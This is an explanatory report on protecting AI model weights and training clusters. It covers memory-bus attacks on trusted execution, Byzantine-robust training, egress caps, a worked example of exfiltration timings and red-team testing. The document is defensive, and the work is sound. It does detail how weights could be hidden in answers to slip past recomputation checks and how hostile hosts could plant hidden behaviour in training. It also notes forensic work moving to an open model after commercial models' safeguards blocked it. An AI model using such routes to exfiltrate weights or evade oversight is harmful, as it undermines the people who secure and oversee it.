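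Intel and AMD do not treat this as a fault in their products. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) reaffirms that the company considers such physical attacks out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a software update cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors.

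A list of approved processors would not stop DDRop, an attack that researchers disclosed in September 2026. TEE.fail only reads the traffic between processor and memory, whereas DDRop makes the memory discard selected new data, so the processor reads the old data instead. The old data still decrypts correctly, and the processor gets no signal that it is out of date. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists $159 of parts for a device that an intruder can install in minutes. On Intel servers, the researchers replaced the recorded hash of their own hostile program with that of a legitimate one, and the processor signed the false record. A key server would then give the hostile program the key to the weights, and checking that the request came from an approved processor in the right building would not prevent this.

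The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that the attacker must already control the server's software and have brief physical access. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that a technician, a supplier or a government could provide that access. Once the device is in place, the rest of the attack runs in software. A guarded data centre makes installation harder, as *TEE Anchor* argues, but a company that rents its machines must rely on someone else's guards and technicians.

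Some attacks need no physical access to the machine. *Mior* (2026) describes a software attack on AMD's SEV-SNP, which protects a virtual machine from the host that runs it. A security processor normally sets up the table that records which memory belongs to which virtual machine. The attack redirects this processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls, so the setup appears to succeed but leaves the protections off. A hostile host can then read and change the protected memory or forge attestations.

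Trusted execution environments therefore help against an intruder with ordinary administrator rights, but they give little reason to assume that the most capable states cannot read a host's memory. Nevo proposes that the US government fund research on AI hardware that resists physical attack and release some of the anti-tampering technology it has so far withheld.

### Requiring two people or several machines

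A company can also prevent one compromised person or machine from carrying out its most powerful operations alone. Thiergart and colleagues would require two people to approve sensitive operations on the weights or the keys that protect them. At least one approver must have the highest of the draft's five staff clearance levels. NIST suggests rotating these duties to make collusion harder.

The benefit of requiring two approvers depends on how many people can approve. If an attacker has a 1% chance per year of taking over each administrator's account, independently of the others, the chance of taking over two particular accounts is 0.01%. But if any two of 20 administrators can approve an operation, the chance of taking over at least two accounts is 1.7%, more than the 1% if one particular administrator could act alone. A company should keep the group of approvers small, even if this makes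 it harder to find two of them at night.

Both people also need to see the real command on a device that the attacker does not control. Otherwise a compromised workstation could display a routine update while submitting a command to delete the weights.

Machines can share responsibility for a key in a similar way. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for splitting a key so that any two machines can recover it but one alone cannot. The owner draws a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the key, and gives each machine one point on the line. Two points determine the line and therefore the key. Lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height, so one point reveals nothing about the key. Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which that is exactly true. To require three machines, the owner uses a parabola instead of a line.

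Suppose a company splits a key among five machines so that any three can recover it. Compromising one or two machines does no harm, but a third gives the attacker the whole key. If each machine has an independent 1% chance of being compromised, the attacker has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting the key. But if all five run the same software, one flaw could expose all of them.

Any machine that reassembles a split key holds the whole key. For digital signatures, several machines can each calculate part of the signature without assembling the key, so key splitting is a good way to protect the keys that approve new software. The inference servers must end up with usable weights, so key splitting helps less with running a model and mainly protects stored copies.

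### Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute prevents an attacker who controls a few servers from steering a chosen person's requests to those servers. It also hides who is making each request by having devices prove that they may use the service with single-use credentials that do not identify the customer.

Apple also limits what a server can reveal later. Servers keep no customer data after answering, and they discard their storage keys whenever they restart. They have no remote command line for administrators, and they can log only types of information that Apple approved in advance. Apple publishes the hash of every version of the server software in a public log that it cannot secretly change. Devices send data only to servers whose attestation matches an entry in that public log, so Apple would have to publish any altered version before devices would accept it.

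Suppose an attacker controls 1% of the servers and each device encrypts its request for ten randomly chosen servers. The chance that at least one of the ten is compromised is 9.6%. Only one server has to answer, but an attacker who can copy the network traffic could decrypt the request on the compromised server even if another server answers it. The attacker could therefore read up to 9.6% of requests, but could not choose which ones. To be sure of reading a particular person's request, the attacker would need to compromise most of the system, which is much more likely to attract attention.

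Someone who uses the service every day will still send an occasional request to a compromised server. The attacker can't tell who sent it unless the text identifies them, for example by including a name or address. The design also doesn't stop an attacker from copying the model on a compromised server, so a lab that served its best model this way would still need to protect the weights.

### Training when some hosts are hostile

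In ordinary training, each host calculates a gradient, which is a list of numbers for how to change each parameter, and the hosts average their gradients. A single compromised host can move the average anywhere by sending large enough numbers. Suppose five hosts report 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and −100 for one parameter. The average is about −19, although the four honest hosts all reported values close to 1.

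In 2017 Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues published Krum, a rule that selects one gradient close to many of the others. With n hosts, of which at most f are hostile, Krum adds up the squared distances from each gradient to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and uses the gradient with the lowest total. In the example, n is 5 and f is 1, so Krum counts two neighbours for each number. It picks 1.0, whose total is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, while the total for −100 is over 20,000.

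Blanchard and colleagues proved that training with Krum still makes progress under certain conditions, including that n, the number of gradients, is greater than 2f + 2, where f is the number of hostile gradients. Training with 100 groups of eight hosts would produce 100 gradients, one per group, so Krum could tolerate up to 48 hostile ones. But one compromised host can spoil its group's gradient, so an attacker with 49 hosts in different groups, about 6% of the 800, would exceed that limit.

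El Mhamdi and colleagues showed in 2018 that an attacker can get around Krum even below this limit by hiding a large change to one parameter in a gradient that seems close to the others overall. The usual small differences between gradients add up, across d parameters, to a distance proportional to the square root of d. With a trillion parameters, one of them could therefore differ by about a million times the usual amount without making the total distance unusual. Their improved rule, Bulyan, needs at least 4f + 3 gradients to tolerate f hostile ones, so 100 groups could tolerate only 24.

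In 2019 Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg showed that hostile hosts can do damage by all shifting their gradients slightly in the same direction, within the normal differences between honest hosts. When 20% of the hosts were hostile, this attack halved the accuracy of a small image-recognition model despite defences such as Krum and Bulyan. It could also plant hidden behaviour without reducing accuracy. In 2021 Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proved that defences that treat each step separately can fail because small shifts add up over time. They proposed having each host average its gradients over many steps before the hosts combine them, which makes a persistent shift easier to distinguish from random variation.

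Krum is also poorly suited to large training runs. It normally uses one gradient and discards the rest, which wastes most of the work and makes each step less accurate. Hosts usually add gradients together as they pass them along, so no machine has to handle them all separately. The machines running Krum would have to handle them separately, and for a trillion-parameter model, 100 gradients at two bytes per number would take up 200 terabytes at every step. Those machines would also become trusted components.

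Most of this research is about machines with different owners and private data. A company that owns the whole cluster knows which data each host should have used, so it can repeat a random sample of the calculations on a separate, trusted host. If it repeats 1% of the steps, a host that falsifies 500 steps has a 0.7% chance of escaping detection. Repeating calculations can also reveal the small shifts that get past Krum, because two honest calculations on the same data differ only by rounding, while gradients from different data differ much more. It does not help against poisoned training data, because the trusted host would calculate the same harmful change.

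## Choosing controls for a given assumption and testing them

Repeating training calculations on a trusted host exposes sabotage only if the attacker does not also control that host. Most controls have a similar weak point, so a company has to decide how far it expects an attacker to get before choosing which controls to buy.

### Which controls still work

In the table, a facility cap is a limit on a site's total outgoing traffic. Trusted execution environments are not listed, but they add some protection in every row except the last, as long as the attacker has only ordinary administrator rights.

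| The attacker controls | Weight theft | Small secrets | Misuse inside | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few hosts | Work: facility cap, host quotas, recomputing answers. Fail: disk encryption, filters on those hosts | Work: separate credentials, hardware security modules. Fail: egress limits | Work: comparing power use with admitted requests. Fail: those hosts' own usage figures | Work: recomputing answers and training steps. Fail: those hosts' own logs |
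| Every inference server | Work: facility cap, recomputing answers. Fail: host quotas, splitting the model | Work: keeping keys and research elsewhere. Fail: egress limits, a separate credential for each server | Work: comparing power use with admitted requests. Fail: looking for servers that behave unlike the rest | Work: recomputing answers. Fail: retrying requests on another server |
| Every host except the boundary devices | Work: facility cap. Fail: recomputing answers, scheduled reinstallation | Work: hardware security modules, against copying keys but not against using them. Fail: egress limits, separate credentials | Work: independent power meters. Fail: the scheduler's records | Work: offline backups. Fail: recomputing, backups that hosts can erase |
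| The boundary devices too | Work: physically slow lines, independent meters as an alarm. Fail: facility cap | As above. Lists of permitted destinations also fail | Work: independent power meters. Fail: records of admitted requests | Work: offline backups. Fail: everything that depends on the network |
| Physical access to the building | Work: searches at the exit, working in pairs. Fail: every network limit | Work: modules that erase keys when someone opens them. Fail: memory encryption in current processors | Work: locked racks, working in pairs. Fail: attestation | Work: backups at another site. Fail: backups in the building |

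Every row has at least one control that works against weight theft. In the lower rows, the only control that works against sabotage is backups, which repair damage but don't prevent it. A company that mainly fears sabotage should therefore spend more on preventing the compromises assumed in those rows, through segmentation, separate credentials and a clean management plane.

### A cluster of 2,000 hosts

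Suppose a company runs 2,000 hosts that cost $500,000 each (all prices in this example are illustrative). Of these, 1,600 are inference servers, each with a full copy of a two-terabyte model that a thief could compress to 144 gigabytes. Together they send customers one terabyte of answers a day, or about 500 billion tokens, over a 100-gigabit-per-second line. The other 400 hosts handle storage, management and research.

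The table shows how long a thief would need to send out the compressed model without delaying customers' answers. Each row adds a control to those above it.

| Controls | 20 inference servers | All 1,600 | All 1,600 and a boundary device |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 seconds | 12 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Facility cap of 1.5 TB a day | 7 hours | 7 hours | 12 seconds |
| Quota of 1.25 GB a day for each server | 12 days | 7 hours | 12 seconds |
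| Recomputing a sample of answers | 17 years | 11 weeks | 12 seconds |
| Second limiter in series | 17 years | 11 weeks | 7 hours |
| Compressed answers, with a cap of 135 GB | 17 years | 11 weeks | 3 days |

An attacker with 20 hosts does the most damage if all 20 are inference servers. The company first pays three engineers for a year, about $1.5 million, to divide the network and the credentials so that the attacker cannot spread from 20 servers to 1,600. The cap and the quotas cost another $1 million and will delay some answers when one server is unusually busy. Reinstalling every host monthly keeps about three out of service at any time, which leaves $1.4 million of hardware idle.

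Two verification servers, which cost another $1 million, recompute one answer in 10,000. A thief who put raw weights into answers would get about 20 megabytes out, on average, before the verifier checked one of those answers and an automatic alarm disconnected the server that produced it. The thief therefore has to hide only a little data in each answer. The 17-year figure assumes a rate of 0.03 bits per token, which the test by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues failed to detect on one model. It also assumes that accomplices receive every answer from the 20 servers.

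The rule that staff may use the weights only through vetted software slows research the most. RAND warns that such software needs careful review, because even a function that returns a single weight can leak the whole model if someone calls it often enough. If the rule takes two hours a week from each of 100 researchers, the company loses about five researcher-years a year. That loss may well matter more to the company than the roughly $5 million it has spent on everything else.

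The attacker can still read and alter 1.25% of customers' conversations, copy any key on the 20 servers and run the model there. Diverting a tenth of the servers' output would give the attacker about 600 million tokens a day.

**An attacker with all the inference servers** makes the quotas useless, because they add up to two terabytes a day, more than the facility cap. Recomputation still works, but the attacker can spread the hidden data over 80 times as many answers. The best control to add next is probably identity checks on customers, which Rinberg and colleagues recommend alongside egress limits. If the checks kept the accomplices' share of all answers to 1%, the theft would take 21 years instead of 11 weeks. The checks would also delay new customers, some of whom will go elsewhere.

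The company could also recompute every answer before sending it. This would require 10–30% more computing power, cost $80–240 million and delay every reply. It would stop the 20 megabytes that otherwise escape before an alarm, which could matter if the attacker is stealing a key but hardly matters for a 144-gigabyte file. The automatic alarm is much better value, although a false alarm may now disconnect the whole site. The attacker can still read every live conversation. They could also divert 1% of each server's work to get five billion tokens a day, which power meters would be unlikely to detect.

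**An attacker who also controls a boundary device** can turn off the cap and send data that never appears in the records the verifier checks. A second limiter from another supplier, with its own administrator, restores the cap for perhaps $1 million. Staff then have to visit both devices whenever the site needs more capacity, and a fault in either one stops the service. The second limiter only counts bytes, so the attacker can still use the 500 gigabytes of spare capacity to send out raw weights and finish in seven hours.

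Compressing the answers extends this to three days. If the small prediction model needs 5% more inference hardware, the extra two and a half days cost $40 million. Three days may still not be enough. In the Hugging Face break-in, about four and a half days passed between the intruder's first action and its last, which came after staff had cut network access (noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 2026). A company that takes this attacker seriously would probably do better to spend the $40 million on a separate site for its most dangerous model, with much less outgoing traffic.

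As a further low-cost precaution, two outgoing lines of 100 megabits per second could replace the fast one if the answers travelled in fairly large pieces, since one terabyte a day averages only 93 megabits per second. Even if the attacker controlled both limiters, stealing the weights would then take 96 minutes instead of 12 seconds. After that, the weights depend on protection inside the accelerators and on the guards at the door.

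### Giving testers a set number of hosts

The assumption that 20 hosts stay 20 is the cheapest to test. The company picks 20 inference servers at random, gives testers administrator rights on them for two weeks, and sets four goals:

- control a twenty-first host
- find a credential that works in another zone
- change a setting on a boundary device
- send out a harmless file faster than the quotas allow.

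The testers record how long each step took, and the security team separately records what it noticed. Some exercises should start from an ordinary employee's account, since an intruder may never need an inference server. Nevo proposes that the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA attack strategically important AI systems every quarter, using insiders' credentials, physical intrusion and flaws not yet made public.

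Testers do not need special skills to refute the assumption. *AI Integrity* (2026) describes Eligible Receiver 97, a classified 1997 exercise in which an NSA team used only public tools and off-the-shelf equipment. The team showed that the defences of US military networks and infrastructure were inadequate. If the testers failed in twelve quarterly exercises in a row, the company could be 95% confident only that each attempt had less than a 22% chance of succeeding.

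More frequent tests would help, but exercises across many hosts take a lot of skilled work. *Incalmo* (2025) proposes automating them with language models. Its example is the 2017 Equifax breach, in which attackers entered through two web servers, found unencrypted credentials on one of them and used these to take data from 48 databases. Checking each server separately could have found the web servers' flaw, but a test of the whole network would also have shown that attackers could use it to reach the databases. Three hundred automated runs in which the attack failed would lower the 22% to 1%, provided that the runs differed enough to count as separate attempts.

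*AI Integrity* recommends running sabotage tests on copies of the training system, because an attack on an actual run could ruin the model and waste millions of dollars, but it concedes that a copy may not be realistic enough. Tests of lateral movement and of the boundary should use the real cluster, because a clean copy would lack its forgotten connections and careless settings.

### What testers found on rented clusters

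The most complete published test of AI clusters also began with testers who controlled a few machines. Between April and July 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 32 clusters from 25 "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI accelerators. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports that the testers had the same access as ordinary customers and looked for ways to reach other customers' systems. They used only publicly known flaws, some more than three years old.

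On one cluster, wrong settings on the internal network exposed 532 host names and endpoints, including other customers'. On another, a single key held by the provider gave administrator rights on every host. A third provider ran software more than two years out of date and had left a control program on each host open to the internet. In one afternoon, the testers built an attack that could run code in another customer's environment. They tried it only on a second account of their own. At a fourth, anyone with one credential for the monitoring system could read the logs of every customer, including banks and a national intelligence agency.

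The container flaw that Wiz disclosed in July 2025 also still worked at several providers. At those providers, the testers took over the virtual machine around the container but did not try to break out of the virtual machine. They therefore showed that the container's isolation failed, but did not test how strong the virtual machine's isolation was.

The monthly reinstallation in the 2,000-host example leaves the software on a host's network card unchanged, so an intruder who had altered that software would remain. Many AI servers have network cards that contain their own small computer, which may enforce the separation between customers. On at least one host, the testers found an open link from the host to this computer. Nanos and colleagues advise blocking the link and reinstalling the card's software along with the host's.

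The article does not give the number of clusters with each fault, so a company cannot use it to estimate how likely its own provider is to have one. The providers had fixed the reported faults by the time the article appeared. Frontier labs also tend to rent whole machines and restrict the provider's access to them, which avoids some of these problems. Even so, the results are a strong reason not to assume that the provider's separation between customers will stop an attacker who controls a few hosts.

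### Testing the egress limit

No company appears to have published a comparable test of an egress limit on an AI cluster. NIST's control SC-7(10) also requires exfiltration tests but lets each organisation decide how often to run them, and Thiergart and colleagues adopt the control without specifying a frequency. Testing every quarter and after every network change would be a sensible start.

For a realistic test, the company can fill a large file with random numbers, which are harmless and do not compress, and try to send it out from 20 servers and then from all 1,600. The test should last longer than a day, partly because a daily cap that resets at midnight would let a thief use one day's allowance just before midnight and the next day's just after. The testers should also switch off a limiter to check that traffic stops, and try to raise the cap from an administrator's ordinary computer.

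Before setting the cap, the company can run the limiter for a month in a mode that only counts traffic, then calculate how many answers each possible cap would have delayed. The same measurements later help to find a thief. Suppose the meters record 1.010 terabytes on a day when the gateway's records, including the overhead of sending messages, account for 1.006 terabytes. The remaining four gigabytes may be harmless, but at four gigabytes a day a thief would finish copying the 144-gigabyte file in 36 days.

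These measures cover only the exits the company knows about. An inventory should list every outgoing path's purpose, maximum speed, limit, administrator and last test. An attacker could send the compressed model out over a forgotten maintenance link of one gigabit per second in 19 minutes, whatever the main cap. The inventory should also list every copy of the weights, because a copy on a researcher's laptop is already outside the boundary. RAND's second level requires a company either to prevent stray copies or to search its network for them regularly. The third level adds thorough sweeps of the premises for unauthorised devices, for example every month.

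### Signs that the assumption has failed

Few signs prove that an attacker has spread further than the threat model allows, and most have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | What it may mean | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The same altered file or odd crash on hosts in unrelated zones | The attacker controls something the zones share, such as the software store | A faulty update |
| Two meters on the same line disagree | Someone has tampered with one of them | A failing meter, or clocks that differ |
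| Someone uses a decoy credential that no real job needs | An intruder has searched that zone | A careless employee |
| Recomputed answers match less often | Servers are hiding data or altering answers | New software |
| Racks use more power than the admitted requests explain | Someone is diverting work | Unusually long requests |
| New administrator accounts that nobody requested | The attacker controls the identity system | Another team's automation |

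Some signs also show how far the attacker has got. If each zone has its own decoy, defenders can count the decoys that have been used to find the minimum number of zones the attacker has entered. If two meters disagree, defenders know that one is wrong but not which, so a third is worth having.

Combining signs reduces false alarms. If each of the six appeared innocently on one day in 20, independently of the others, staff would see at least one on about a quarter of days, but three or more on the same day only about once in 15 months. Hugging Face used a language model to sort through security alerts, and several related signals together exposed a break-in. The break-in ran over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day.

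### What to do when it fails

Staff should cut the outgoing connection first, because they can do it before they know which hosts the attacker controls. Doing so stops the service, so the company should decide in advance who may order it and on what evidence. OpenAI's staff saw a warning about their agents in June 2026 and let the test continue. If an outage would be too disruptive, staff can lower the cap on outgoing traffic to a small fraction of its normal level while they investigate. Cutting the connection also alerts the attacker that someone has noticed, so staff should disconnect the backups and pause training at the same time.

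The defender should next work out what happened by examining copies of the logs on a clean machine. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to examine. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Defenders should have a model they can run themselves ready before an incident.

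Staff then change the keys, using newly installed machines and a clean key-distribution system so that the attacker does not receive the new ones. They start with keys that sign software or issue other credentials, because an attacker who keeps one of those can undo the rest of the work.

Rebuilding starts with the management plane, because it reinstalls everything else. At the normal pace of 67 hosts a day, rebuilding the 2,000-host cluster would take a month, during which hosts not yet rebuilt could reinfect those that had been. Reinstalling hosts in batches of 200, at an hour per batch, would take ten hours, but only if the company has practised it and the storage system can keep up. The firmware on the network cards and other components also needs reinstalling.

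Finally, the company has to replace the assumption. If investigators find 60 compromised servers but the threat model assumed at most 20, raising the number to 60 is rarely enough. Unless they can find what stopped the attacker from compromising more, the company should plan for an attacker who controls every inference server.

### The boundary first, or ideas first?

People who have studied the problem disagree about what a lab should secure first. The argument for starting with the network boundary is that a cap on outbound data works even if the company is wrong about how many hosts the attacker controls. Brown and colleagues spend most of their paper showing how a thief could get around such limits, but still call them one of the most straightforward and effective defences. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, says that merely forcing thieves to attempt a physical theft would be "a big win".

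One objection is that the boundary protects model weights, when research methods need protection more urgently. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of how to protect these methods, notes that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. An attacker can learn such a method from a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The experts in the study rated approaches through people, rather than computers, as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. *Lock Down the Labs*, a 2024 essay from Situational Awareness, argued that labs needed to protect these secrets "starting yesterday", while security for the weights would matter most as models approached human-level ability. It added that weight security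 takes years of preparation, which is a reason to begin both early.

The other objection is that strict security slows research. Limits around weight enclaves may rule out training across several sites, and a tight cap can inconvenience customers. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, adds that when a company restricts who may know about its models and algorithms, fewer people look at each problem. He thinks companies are right to care about these drawbacks.

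Brundage's point is a stronger argument against securing ideas than against securing the boundary. A cap on an inference site hardly affects researchers' daily work, but protecting ideas means restricting whom they talk to, where they work and, at the highest levels, where they travel. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more sharply for ideas than for weights. Their experts mostly agreed that strong measures were expensive and were necessary against the strongest attackers, but disagreed about whether the benefit justified the cost.

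Whether a thief would gain more from stolen ideas or a stolen model depends on what the thief lacks. A state with plenty of accelerators but weaker methods would gain most from ideas, which it could use in all its future models. A criminal group, or a state with few accelerators, could do little with a training method but could run a stolen model straight away. Employees also legitimately take ideas with them when they change jobs, so even strict rules may delay the spread of ideas by only months, whereas a model kept in the building stays secret for as long as the controls hold.

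For most labs, the order of spending is less controversial than the dispute over protecting weights or ideas suggests. Separate credentials, prompt software updates and a list of outgoing paths protect both, and both of RAND's studies find that the lowest levels of security cost little. Next, at a site with little outgoing traffic, a cap on that traffic is cheap enough to install without settling the dispute. The hard choice is how to spend the next $40 million, which could delay a theft from a busy inference site by a few more days or pay for a separate, more restricted place for the lab's most valuable research.
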